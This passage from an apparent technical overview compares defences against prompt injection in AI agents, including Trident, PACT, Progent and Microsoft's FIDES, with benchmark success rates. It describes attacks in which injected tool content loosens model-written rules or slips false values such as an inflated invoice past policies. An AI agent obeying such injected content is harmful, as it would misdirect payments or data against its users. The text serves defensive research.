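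All these designs need someone to decide what an agent may do. The rules may use a server's annotations if the host trusts the server, but someone still has to decide how the rules treat each annotation. In Trident, an administrator sets the outer limits by hand, such as a list of approved vendors and a cap on payments. In a week-long trial of PACT, Fan and colleagues needed 75 minutes to set up rules for 15 tools. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls.

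Hand-written rules don't always add much. When generic rules replaced them in Trident, GPT-4.1 completed 52.5 percent of attacked runs instead of 54.2 percent. The share of attacks that succeeded when every request was approved rose from 4.1 to 5.8 percent. On these tasks, the hand-written rules helped mainly by automatically blocking some calls that would otherwise have needed the user's approval.

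A developer could let a model write the rules, but if that model reads tool results, an injected instruction can loosen them. Progent, another defence, has a model write rules from the user's request and update them as tool results arrive. With every update approved, 7.0 to 41.8 percent of attacks on Progent succeeded in ReplanInject. Trident's rule-writing model never reads tool results, so any call its rules don't cover has to go to the user.

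### False facts

A policy can block an instruction from the wrong source and still let a false statement through. In the caterer example, Trident takes the account number from the company's own vendor records, so the email can't redirect the payment to a new account. But the amount appears only in the email, and Trident accepts any amount up to the cap, here $5,000, so an inflated invoice below the cap could go through.

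Requiring an answer in a fixed format doesn't help either. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes 78 test tasks in which the attacker replaces a correct value with a false one of the same type. An agent could check the value against a trusted source if there were one, but some facts can be checked only at the untrusted source. The paper's example is the identifier of the code repository that provides a certain function. If the agent isn't allowed to rely on the repository's own page, it can't complete the task.

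### What is in use

Companies have begun to ship parts of this approach. Safe Url covers links in ChatGPT, pages and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches in its Deep Research feature. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that prompts the user about unexpected communication.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES gives every piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private. The labels follow the content through tool calls, and the framework applies the developer's policies before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft also advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

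Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Policy enforces written access rules while an agent runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes such rules as little more than access lists. An access list can prevent the assistant from using `send_email` at all, but it wouldn't distinguish an address the user gave from one in the notes.

Products of this kind depend on approvals to remain useful. On ReplanInject, when FIDES simply denied calls that broke its policy, it completed only 4.4 percent of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 3.0 percent with Sonnet 4.5, even without an attack. With the released version's approval option, it completed 36.6 percent of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and 75.2 percent with Sonnet 4.5, the latter higher than Trident's rate. But about 6 percent of attacks then succeeded if the user granted every request, and FIDES's formal guarantee doesn't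 cover calls that break its policy but that the user approves.
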